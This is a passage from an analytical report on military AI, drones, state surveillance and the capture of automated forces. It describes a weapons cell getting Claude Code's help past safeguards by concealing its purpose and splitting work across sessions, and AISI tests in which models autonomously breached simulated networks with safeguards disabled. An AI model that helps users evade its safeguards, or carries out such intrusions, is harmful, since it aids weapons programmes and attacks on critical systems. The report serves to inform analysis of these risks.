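Groups can also use AI to design weapons, including weapons that contain no AI. The best evidence is in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude. It describes six cases involving conventional weapons, which the company found by investigating its own users.

In one case, a cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. The cell used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and tests software, in place of human engineers. Claude helped it develop guidance and control code, which estimates where a vehicle is and steers it. The cell ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the first copy's code.

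Claude's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests, but some got through because the cell concealed the purpose of its work and spread it over many sessions. The cell eventually test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours it asked Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests that the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. The company banned the accounts and shared information with governments and other firms, but by then the cell had built simulation tools that it could use without Claude.

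The case shows that a weapons programme can delegate software work to AI, but it doesn't show how much the AI helped. Across its weapons development cases, Anthropic found that the users already had the relevant hardware and experience with it. Nobody can compare the cell's progress with what it would have achieved without Claude, and one failed test is weak evidence of the software's quality, since rockets also fail for mechanical reasons.

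All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. The company has reason to appear vigilant, but also some reason not to advertise that a missile programme used its product. It chose these cases because they were notable and new, so they don't show how common such projects are. It also can't see what groups do with AI models they download and run on their own computers.

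Anthropic also does not say whom the cell worked for. The Houthis govern most of northern Yemen, where they collect taxes and run ministries. It is hard to imagine anyone developing ballistic missiles there without their knowledge, though this is an inference from the location. If it is right, the cell was more like a government weapons laboratory than a terrorist cell in a rented flat, and it had far more space and protection than most non-state groups could expect.

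The case closest to the autonomous weapons that Russell fears involves a small team in Russia, probably freelancers. They tried to build a swarm of attack drones that would share information and keep working if some were lost. In their design, software on each drone could choose a target, including a person, and trigger the explosion without human approval. The team used footage from Ukraine to train a program to tell enemy equipment from friendly equipment, tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto circuit boards. Anthropic doesn't report that the swarm flew. The team claimed to have received money from Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

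The other four cases appear to involve work for states or their arms industries. Users in China worked on a system to intercept torpedoes, software for jamming and attacking air defences, and intelligence about microwave weapons. At one point, the software's default scenario had twelve targets in Taiwan. A user in Moscow looked for ways to buy restricted goods for Russian government and defence customers. Only the Yemen case therefore likely involves an armed movement fighting for itself, though that movement also governs territory.

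None of the six cases involved Anthropic's most capable models. The company's tests found that AI systems are steadily improving at simulated weapons design, so later systems may give more help than these users received.

### Access, autonomy and scale

Simple armed drones are now so widely available that price and access don't explain which conflicts have the most drone attacks. ZMINA's *Drone arms race intensifies in Asia Pacific* reports ACLED counts, covering all sides, of 4,704 drone events in Myanmar between January 2021 and October 2025, more than forty times Pakistan's 110. Afghanistan had 61. Militants in Pakistan can buy much the same quadcopters, but they don't have a nationwide uprising behind them or donors abroad who pay for drones.

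There is much less evidence of autonomy. None of the governments that answered UNOCT's questionnaire reported AI in a group's armed drones. But those answers are more than three years old, and people who recover a wrecked drone may not be able to tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The nearest examples are the disputed Kargu-2 incident in Libya and the Russian team's unfinished swarm, and neither shows that a non-state group has attacked with autonomous weapons.

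Jamming gives groups a good reason to want autonomous drones, but there are simpler solutions. Narang (2025), writing for an Indian military think tank, describes resistance groups in Myanmar adopting drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The pilot steers through the cable, so radio jammers can't block the signal. Better jammers therefore won't necessarily push groups towards autonomous weapons. Each drone still needs a trained pilot, though, which limits how many a group can use at once.

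These groups are furthest from Russell's scenario in scale. In November 2024 Myanmar's resistance attacked an airbase and an infantry base in Meiktila with 24 drones, damaging two aircraft and two weapons factories. The operation took nearly a year to plan, and the groups lost a dozen drones in trials and in the attack itself. An attack with 10,000 drones would be about 400 times as large. By Russell's reckoning, the groups had little need for autonomy with so few drones.

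Organisation may limit non-state groups more than money does. In Myanmar, units that each built and flew their own drones quickly invented new tactics, but the Centre on Armed Groups' *Drone warfare and technological change in Myanmar* finds that this independence also fragmented command and made large coordinated operations difficult. Software could coordinate the drones, but the commanders who own them would still have to agree on a target and keep the plan secret while they prepared.

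## How states use military AI today and who can refuse

Armies have much of what Myanmar's resistance lacks, including factories, engineers and a single chain of command. How easily a ruler could turn those resources on his own citizens depends partly on how many people must still cooperate before a machine helps to kill, detain or follow someone, and on whether those people know enough to object.

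### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had developed Lavender to rate how closely a person's behaviour resembled that of known militants. At one point Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) note in *From Democracies to Autocracies* that the warning signs included changing phones and addresses every few months, which many people do in a war.

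Lavender recommends people as targets and leaves the attack to others, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. An analyst approves the name, other officers plan the strike, and a pilot drops the bomb. Any of them could refuse. But analysts reportedly spent only about 20 seconds on each name, to check that the target was male. That check would miss any man Lavender had marked by mistake. The reported error rate was 10%, or 3,700 people if it applied to all 37,000 on the list. At that pace, one analyst could get through the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The pilot would normally know even less about the target than the analyst did.

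The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's directives. Much of the dispute is about whether this verification was real, and outsiders can't settle it because Abraham's sources are anonymous and the army has not published its records. Sania and colleagues report an unconfirmed allegation that the army has stopped using Lavender.

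Intelligence staff sometimes refuse orders. In 2014, 43 veterans and reservists of Unit 8200 signed a public letter refusing to take part in surveillance of Palestinians. A unit that compiles target lists by hand needs many people like them, and each has some time to notice what the list is for. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, staff who used it had little of that time.

### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

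Most attack drones in Ukraine have a remote pilot, but jamming often cuts the radio link just before the drone arrives. *Terminal guidance* is software that takes over for the last part of the flight. The pilot finds a vehicle through the drone's camera and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then follows that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

A drone with terminal guidance isn't an autonomous weapon, because a person still picks the individual target. Some anti-tank missiles have worked in much the same way since the 1990s. But if the link is down after the drone locks on, the pilot can't call it off. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away and flies at 100 km/h will hit about 18 seconds later.

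The larger effect is that an army needs fewer pilots. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 hits would take about 670 flights without guidance and about 130 with it. The figures must vary with jamming, but a commander who needs a fifth as many flights can do the same damage with far fewer willing pilots. The flying is also easier to learn, so the commander can more quickly replace a pilot who refuses.

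Software that recognises vehicles could let the same drones choose targets for themselves. In 2023 the developer of the Ukrainian Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* that the drone had already attacked this way on a small scale. None of this shows whether the pilots would obey an unlawful order at home, because nobody has asked them to attack their own parliament, and they have little reason to refuse to defend their country against an invasion.

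### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior leaders a memo setting out his AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy has seven lead projects (Department of War, 2026). One, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A *kill chain* is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. A third gives the department's three million staff direct access to leading AI models.

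Hegseth told the department to treat military AI as a race. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems don't do what people intend. He wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. An official who denies a data request from the department's AI office must justify the denial within seven days. Hegseth also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to eliminate, and created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

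These officials can cause delays even though they don't fire weapons, as the colonel who controlled Seoul's airspace did in 2024. Fewer of them will feel able to do that in a department that counts delay as failure. The 30-day target also leaves testers little time to find a hidden flaw, let alone the kind of secret loyalty that worries Forethought.

The unclassified memo contains no order to remove people from decisions to strike, and nothing about using AI against Americans. A separate Pentagon policy still requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because that policy is a directive rather than a statute, the board may be able to waive it, but the memo doesn't settle whether it can.

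Hegseth addressed "responsible AI" under a separate heading from the blockers he wanted to remove, although Defense One (2026) counted it among them. Under that heading, he told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. One supplier had already objected to such terms.

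### Anthropic's refusal

The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million to bring Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department of War's AI platform, according to the Italian article *Anthropic perde in appello contro il Pentagono* (2026).

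That September, the department asked for Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him three days to accept the department's wording. Amodei refused on 26 February. These dates come from the later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

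On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a *supply-chain risk*. This label lets the government shut a supplier out of sensitive systems. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved the label for foreign adversaries. Hegseth made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

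Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures temporarily on 26 March and permanently on 27 August. She wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's record as "slim". Lin found no evidence that the company could secretly access models running on national security systems. She also noted that days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force it to supply its technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports both findings.

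The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the challenge under the second law, instead ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions by training them into the model, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage" when needed. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

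Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not mean it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The department may keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from using it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it had reversed three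 major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had announced no decision by late November 2026, so the designation remained in force.

### Whose power did the refusal limit?

The government's argument is about democracy as much as security. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and Congress can outlaw a use of AI that it dislikes. If every supplier could forbid the uses it objected to, a handful of executives would make defence policy. Anthropic reportedly also wanted the right to suspend its service if it detected forbidden uses, which could be dangerous during an operation.

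Anthropic can also be seen as doing what the officers in Seoul did. The two uses it refused, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, would help a ruler who expected people to disobey, since the weapons replace soldiers and the surveillance finds opponents. Requiring these uses to be "lawful" doesn't limit them very firmly. American agencies have bought people's location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and no American statute bans autonomous weapons. The executive also judges first what the law allows. A court may overrule it months later, which is too late if the purpose was to stop an election.

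The strength of each argument depends largely on whether the government can replace the supplier. If the department can switch to another company within 180 days, Anthropic's refusal delays it and costs it money but doesn't stop it from doing anything, so the company has little power over the state. If there is no substitute, the refusal might stop an abuse, but Anthropic could use the same leverage to influence an ordinary war. It's therefore hard to argue both that the company was a strong safeguard and that it had no troubling power.

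Withholding a product is still much less dangerous than controlling how the army uses it. Anthropic stated its restrictions openly, and they could only block uses of its models. A company that secretly made military systems loyal to itself could use those systems for its own ends. The appeals court's majority was right that a company able to train a model to refuse some tasks has influence over it. But every AI supplier trains its models, and Lin called Claude no riskier than any other "black box" system. Replacing Anthropic with a more compliant company leaves the government just as dependent on a supplier's training, and may not make hidden manipulation any easier to find.

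The refusal was also narrow. Claude reportedly played a part in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported in March that the Pentagon was still using Claude in the bombing of Iran after the dispute began. The US military said humans made the final decisions in Iran.

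Microsoft made a similar decision in September 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli defence unit. The *Guardian* had reported that Unit 8200 stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on the company's cloud. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere.

Refusing is expensive, which will matter to the next supplier even if Anthropic eventually wins its case. Anthropic says its designation as a supply chain risk has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could bear that because it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, but few defence contractors could. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports Henderson's warning that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

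### Six AI systems compared

In June 2026, Sania and colleagues published a comparison of AI systems that can enable authoritarian practices. They chose one system from each of six countries, four of which were democracies by the indexes they used.

| System | Where and for what | What investigators or auditors reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | Licence-plate tracking in over 6,000 US cities | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits reveal little |
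| Facial recognition vans | 13 British police forces | Officers have wide discretion over when to use them |
| SlimmeCheck | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Identifying suspected militants in Gaza | Analysts checked names for about 20 seconds |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Policing in Xinjiang, China | It combines medical, location and other data on Uyghurs |
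| Sfera | Facial recognition on the Moscow metro | Police used it to detain 141 people over protests |

The researchers collected public material on each system, such as leaked screenshots, audits, procurement notices and government statements, mostly in July and August 2025. They traced each system through ten stages, from idea to current use. At each stage they looked for features that support six characteristics of authoritarian rule, including the erosion of accountability and *symbolic safeguards*, which are formal protections that don't constrain anyone in practice.

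They found many of the same features in democracies and autocracies, such as merged databases, exemptions for the police, and users who ignored the safeguards, though they had expected large differences. They also found that the systems didn't need advanced AI. The Xinjiang platform uses sophisticated cameras, but fairly simple rules determine whom the police detain. This is some evidence that repression is worth worrying about before the far more capable systems in Forethought's scenarios exist.

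Amsterdam's city officials formally shut down SlimmeCheck after audits found that it was biased and performed worse than the existing process. They could do so because they had tested it before relying on it and had published the results. The Israeli army may also have dropped Lavender. The other four systems are expanding.

Flock Safety's camera network complicates the earlier argument for dividing an automated force between rival commanders. The cameras belong to many towns, businesses and residents' associations, and Sania and colleagues found that this made the network harder to oversee. While a coup plotter needs most of the army's units to cooperate, someone who wants to misuse a shared camera network needs only one user willing to run the search. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had an abortion. If 100 police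 departments could each search the whole network, and each would independently refuse an improper request with probability 0.95 (an invented number), the chance that all of them would refuse is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Dividing control therefore protects people only if several owners must agree before the system can be used.

The study can't establish how common any of this is. It covers only six cases, and the researchers picked systems that already fitted their categories of concern, so the worrying features they found are unsurprising. They left it to later research to examine features that might protect people. They also relied on English-language sources about secretive systems, and treated a cancelled welfare trial and the policing of Xinjiang as comparable. Finding the same features in Amsterdam and Xinjiang suggests that calling a country a democracy doesn't establish that its safeguards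 work, though it doesn't mean the two places are similarly dangerous.

### Robots in domestic policing

Police have used armed robots only occasionally, judging by the well-documented cases. In July 2016 police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi. In 2022 the Israeli army installed a remotely controlled gun above a checkpoint in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. It fires tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and its software helps the operator follow a target.

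People controlled the weapons in all three places, so none was autonomous. But the Haryana drones did change who could refuse, because protesters couldn't talk to the operators the way Beijing's crowds could talk to the first troops sent against them in 1989.

Outsiders have sometimes halted plans to arm robots and drones. San Francisco's governing board voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. Earlier that year Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced a Taser-armed drone for use in schools. Nine of its twelve ethics board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The public heard about both plans before anyone used the weapons, which wouldn't happen with a secret military programme.

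### What the evidence implies about a seizure of power

No country has an automated army yet, so no coup or self-coup can have depended on one. Drones may have played a smaller role in some recent plot. South Korean prosecutors allege that President Yoon had drones flown over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, which he denies. Even if the prosecutors are right, Yoon still relied on soldiers when he tried to close the parliament two months later.

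The observable change so far is a reduction in some human checks, though the evidence for it varies in quality. Anonymous officers described the 20-second reviews in Gaza, and the army disputes their account. Hegseth's memo is public, but it contains instructions that officials may follow slowly or not at all. The effect of terminal guidance on the number of pilots is calculated from reported hit rates.

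Fewer checks lead to a seizure of power only if someone turns the systems on his own country's institutions, the people who still run those systems comply, and courts, legislators and rival units then fail to stop him in time. Nobody has observed these steps with an automated force. Nearly every army today is still in the top row of the twenty-unit model's table, because machines have taken over parts of many jobs without replacing whole units.

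Surveillance can help a ruler before he needs any troops. Moscow residents who had joined earlier protests reported that police arrested them ahead of large holidays, before any demonstration had begun. If the police can reliably do this, the government never has to ask a soldier to fire on a crowd. It still needs police officers to make the arrests, and China hired tens of thousands of them in Xinjiang while building its surveillance system there. But an officer told to detain one man at a metro station is less likely to refuse than a soldier told to fire on a crowd.

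## Whether outsiders can capture an automated force

A militia that can't build thousands of working drones might try to take them from a government. Drones that automatically carry out a ruler's orders would also carry out a thief's if his orders passed their checks for authenticity.

An attacker could capture an automated force in several ways. *Physical theft* means taking the machines themselves, for instance by overrunning a depot. In a *software hijack*, the attacker takes over the programs that command the machines. In an *insider betrayal*, someone with lawful access uses it for the attackers or for himself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that an enemy would find a cyberattack on an automated army especially attractive because it could give him control of the army's weapons, whereas most attacks can only destroy them.

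### What a captor still needs

Military drones are usually built to accept an order only if it comes with the right *cryptographic key*, a secret number that shows an authorised person sent it. Outsiders who capture such drones need this key, and they also have to keep the drones running, communicate with them and tell them what to attack.

| Requirement | Physical theft | Software hijack | Insider betrayal |
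|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | Usually missing | The attacker has to obtain or get around them | The insider may already hold some |
| Maintenance | The thief needs parts and mechanics | The owner's crews do it until they notice | The owner's crews do it until they notice |
| Communications | The thief needs a new network | The owner's network, until the owner cuts it | The owner's network, until the owner cuts it |
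| Targeting data | Whatever the machines have stored | The owner's data | The owner's data, and knowledge of how to use it |
| Likely duration | Months or years | Minutes to days | Hours to days, or longer if colleagues join |

Autonomy removes some of these requirements. A stolen drone that finds its own targets doesn't need a radio link or a trained pilot. But it will still search for the targets its previous owner programmed. If an army built it to attack the pickup trucks that militias drive, a militia that steals it has to change the target profile before launching it near its own fighters.

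### Mosul and Kabul

Islamic State fighters captured Mosul, Iraq's second city, in June 2014 after a much larger garrison collapsed. The following year, Iraq's prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, said the army had lost 2,300 Humvees there. The group drove some into battle and filled others with explosives to use as armoured car bombs. It had less success with aircraft. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, reported in October 2014 that Islamic State had flown three captured jets in Syria with help from former Iraqi officers. Syria's government said it destroyed two of them soon afterwards.

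The Taliban captured far more when they took over Afghanistan in August 2021. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on the country's security forces, according to SIGAR (2026), the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. Defense One (2025) reports that the equipment it supplied included 427,300 weapons and at least 162 aircraft, and that about $7.1 billion worth of equipment ended up with the Taliban. The weapons figure includes those the Afghan forces had already lost or worn out. *Afghan watchdog* (Norman, 2025) cites a Pentagon watchdog's count of 316,260 weapons for the Afghan forces. SIGAR couldn't inspect any of the equipment after the takeover, so nobody outside Afghanistan knows how much of it works.

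The Afghan air force's aircraft are the most useful comparison for an automated force because they need expert maintenance. Defense Daily's *Demilitarization of 73 Aircraft in Kabul May Have Involved 8 Types* reports that the air force had 167 usable aircraft on 30 June 2021. Cunningham and Windrem's *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* describes how pilots then flew nearly a quarter of all Afghan military aircraft abroad to escape the Taliban. American troops disabled 73 more at Kabul airport. Mitzer and Oliemans (2021), who track military equipment through photographs and video, estimated that September that the Taliban could fly eight light attack helicopters, about a dozen Russian-made transport helicopters and four American Black Hawks. That is about a seventh of the number usable in June.

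Many aircraft had maintenance problems before the Taliban reached them. American contractors did much of the maintenance, and officials knew by January 2021 that without them no type of aircraft would stay fit for combat for more than a few months, according to Vertical's *Taliban captures Afghan helicopters as last U.S. personnel evacuated*. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) found that fewer aircraft were available after the contractors' on-site work ended in May 2021. A modern force can therefore become much less useful to anyone who captures it when its suppliers leave.

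But the Taliban kept some aircraft going for longer than many people expected. An analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses told NPR that the Black Hawks would break and the Taliban wouldn't be able to fix them (Michigan Public, 2021). They have since restored some, including one that was in service in 2024, according to Militarnyi's *The Taliban have managed to restore some of the UH-60A Black Hawks*. The Taliban claim to have repaired about half of the damaged American-supplied aircraft. They probably made this progress because about 4,300 people from the old air force had joined them, according to the same American inspector general's report, which Everstine summarises in *Taliban Trying To Grow Nascent Air Force, Repair Aircraft Left Behind*. A group that captures machines is in a much better position if it can also recruit the people who worked with them.

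The Taliban had no such difficulty with simple equipment. Rifles and night-vision goggles take little training to use, and a group with hundreds of similar vehicles can strip some of them for parts. SIGAR concluded that the captured equipment and bases had become the core of the new Taliban government's security forces. Some of the weapons also went to the Pakistani Taliban, a separate non-state group that attacks Pakistan, according to UN monitors and a *Washington Post* investigation cited by Dawn.

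Small attack drones would probably need upkeep closer to that of rifles than of Black Hawks, because they are simple to store and most fly only once. A thief who got past the software locks could use a thousand of them before maintenance became a problem, but they would then be used up. Large automated vehicles would need the kind of support that the Afghan air force lost.

An uncrewed fleet also has no pilots to fly it to safety. Many Afghan crews separately decided to leave, and they flew out a quarter of the country's aircraft. If the fleet had been automated, a single technician might have sent all of it abroad or handed it to the Taliban.

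### Intercepted drones

There is no well-documented public case of a non-state group using software to take control of a military drone and fire its weapons. The confirmed incidents are less serious. In December 2009, American officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had used a $26 program to record video from Predator drones, which the Pentagon had left unencrypted. Seeing the video would have helped the militants hide, but they couldn't steer the drones.

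In an authorised test in 2012, researchers from the University of Texas made a small civilian helicopter drone change course by feeding it false information about its position. Ukraine has used similar interference against Russian attack drones, some of which have strayed into Belarus. Diverting a drone can protect a city, but making it attack a target of the defender's choice is much harder.

Iran has made the boldest claims. In December 2011 it displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone that had come down on its territory. President Barack Obama asked for it back, which confirmed that Iran had it. Iran said its electronic warfare specialists had brought the drone down, while American officials blamed a malfunction. In 2019 an Iranian commander claimed that his forces had also penetrated the controls of several American drones over Syria and Iraq. Nobody outside Iran has publicly confirmed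 this.

A captured drone may be useful to copy even if the captor can't fly it. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officers described as a copy of the RQ-170, a US stealth drone. But Iran is a state with an aircraft industry, and few militias could copy a stealth drone.

These incidents are a biased sample, because an army that lost control of an armed drone would have good reason to call it an accident, and an enemy that found the drone in a field might well claim to have hijacked it. The lack of a confirmed takeover is some evidence that takeovers are hard, but it is weaker evidence about an automated army, which would be a more valuable target than any drone flown in 2009 or 2011.

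### AI systems and simulated networks

AI could make software hijacks easier for groups without skilled hackers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures models' hacking ability on *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into on its own. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers an April 2026 test on a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts.

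A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview failed it in April, but a newer version succeeded in some attempts in May. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range so far.

| Range | AI model | Successful runs |
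|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A model that succeeds in only 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones may be luck. At 95% confidence, twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true rate of at least about 78% under the same conditions.

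AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and, unlike in The Last Ones, did not plant a route for the attacker. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it, although AISI had expected no public model to do so in 2026. An army that relies on expert review of its own command system could also miss a route that a model can find. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports, so a lack of money wouldn't stop many groups.

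The conditions favoured the attacker, though. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and nobody was defending the network. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools or a human partner could help the models.

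A military command system differs from these ranges in more important ways than its number of computers. It may have no connection to the internet, and it uses specialised radios and weapons software that an outsider can't easily study. The models finished Zero Energy when they obtained a scrambled version of an administrator's password, but someone hijacking a military system would still have to give orders that the weapons accept, choose targets and stay in control while trained staff tried to remove them. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

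Zero Energy, the simulated company, keeps all its computers on site, which AISI considers unusual because most organisations now use cloud services. This common caveat is weaker for armies than for companies, because closed military networks are often more like the simulation.

A non-state group would also need a model that would carry out its requests. *Open-weight* models are the obvious choice because anyone can download them and run them unmonitored. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that, in AISI's tests, an open-weight model released in June 2026 matched one of the best closed models from four months earlier on separate cyber tasks. AISI cautioned in July that this doesn't show whether open models will match the recent jumps in ability. Haigh expects open models to reach the level of the Zero Energy results during 2027.

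### Are military systems better protected?

States have protected some weapons very well. The United States puts coded locks on nuclear weapons and requires more than one person to authorise their use, and no outsider is known to have launched one. Armies can also pay for isolated networks and round-the-clock monitoring that most companies would find too expensive.

The record for ordinary weapons is worse. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined between 2012 and 2017. Two testers got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Officials in charge of the weapons believed the systems were secure and dismissed some results as unrealistic. The Pentagon may have fixed these flaws since, but the officials' confidence is a reason to be sceptical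 when an army says its systems are safe.

A large automated force would probably be harder to protect than a nuclear arsenal. It would have many more machines, several suppliers and frequent software updates, and commanders would want to use it often. Putting security equipment on a cheap drone is also impractical if the equipment costs more than the drone.

These protections help least against insiders. In August 2023 a Russian pilot, Maksim Kuzminov, flew his military helicopter to Ukraine after months of contact with Ukrainian intelligence. Two crew members who hadn't known of the plan died. A technician who betrayed an automated force might bring over hundreds of machines, with no crew on board to deceive or overpower.

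For now, a militia is unlikely to hijack a national automated force without inside help. A foreign intelligence service would have a better chance, but a state that took control of its enemy's drones would be waging war, which is neither proliferation to a non-state group nor a coup.

### Central command as a shared weakness

Software that lets one leader direct a whole force can let one intruder do the same. As an invented example, suppose an army keeps 1,000 drones in 20 depots of 50, all taking orders from one command system. If thieves have a 10% chance each year of emptying one depot, the expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5 drones a year. If a hijacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over the command system, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 drones a year. By this measure, the hijack is the larger danger even though it is only a tenth as likely as the theft.

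Now suppose the army divides the drones among five separate command systems, each with the same 1% risk. The expected loss is still 10 drones a year. But a plotter who needs 750 drones to seize the capital has to take over four systems at once, which has a chance of about 1 in 20 million if the systems fail independently. A militia that wants only 200 drones has five systems to try, so its chance of getting them rises from 1% to 4.9%. Dividing command therefore protects against a coup much better than against theft, which it may make more likely.

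The army could instead require two independent systems to approve every attack. An intruder would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into both. An enemy who only wanted to stop the force from fighting would need to disable one system, which doubles the chance of success from 1% to about 2%. Generals who expect a war may care more about this risk than about a coup. All of these odds assume that the systems don't share a flaw or a secret loyalty.

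How long the intruder keeps control also matters. A militia that wants an arsenal gains little from hijacking machines that the army retakes the next morning, although it could do terrible damage overnight. A plotter inside the government may need only one night, because he could use it to arrest the people who would have retaken the machines.

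## How experts rank the two dangers

Many experts have warned about one danger or the other, but few have said which worries them more. Those few were usually comparing somewhat different things.

### Amodei on seizing power

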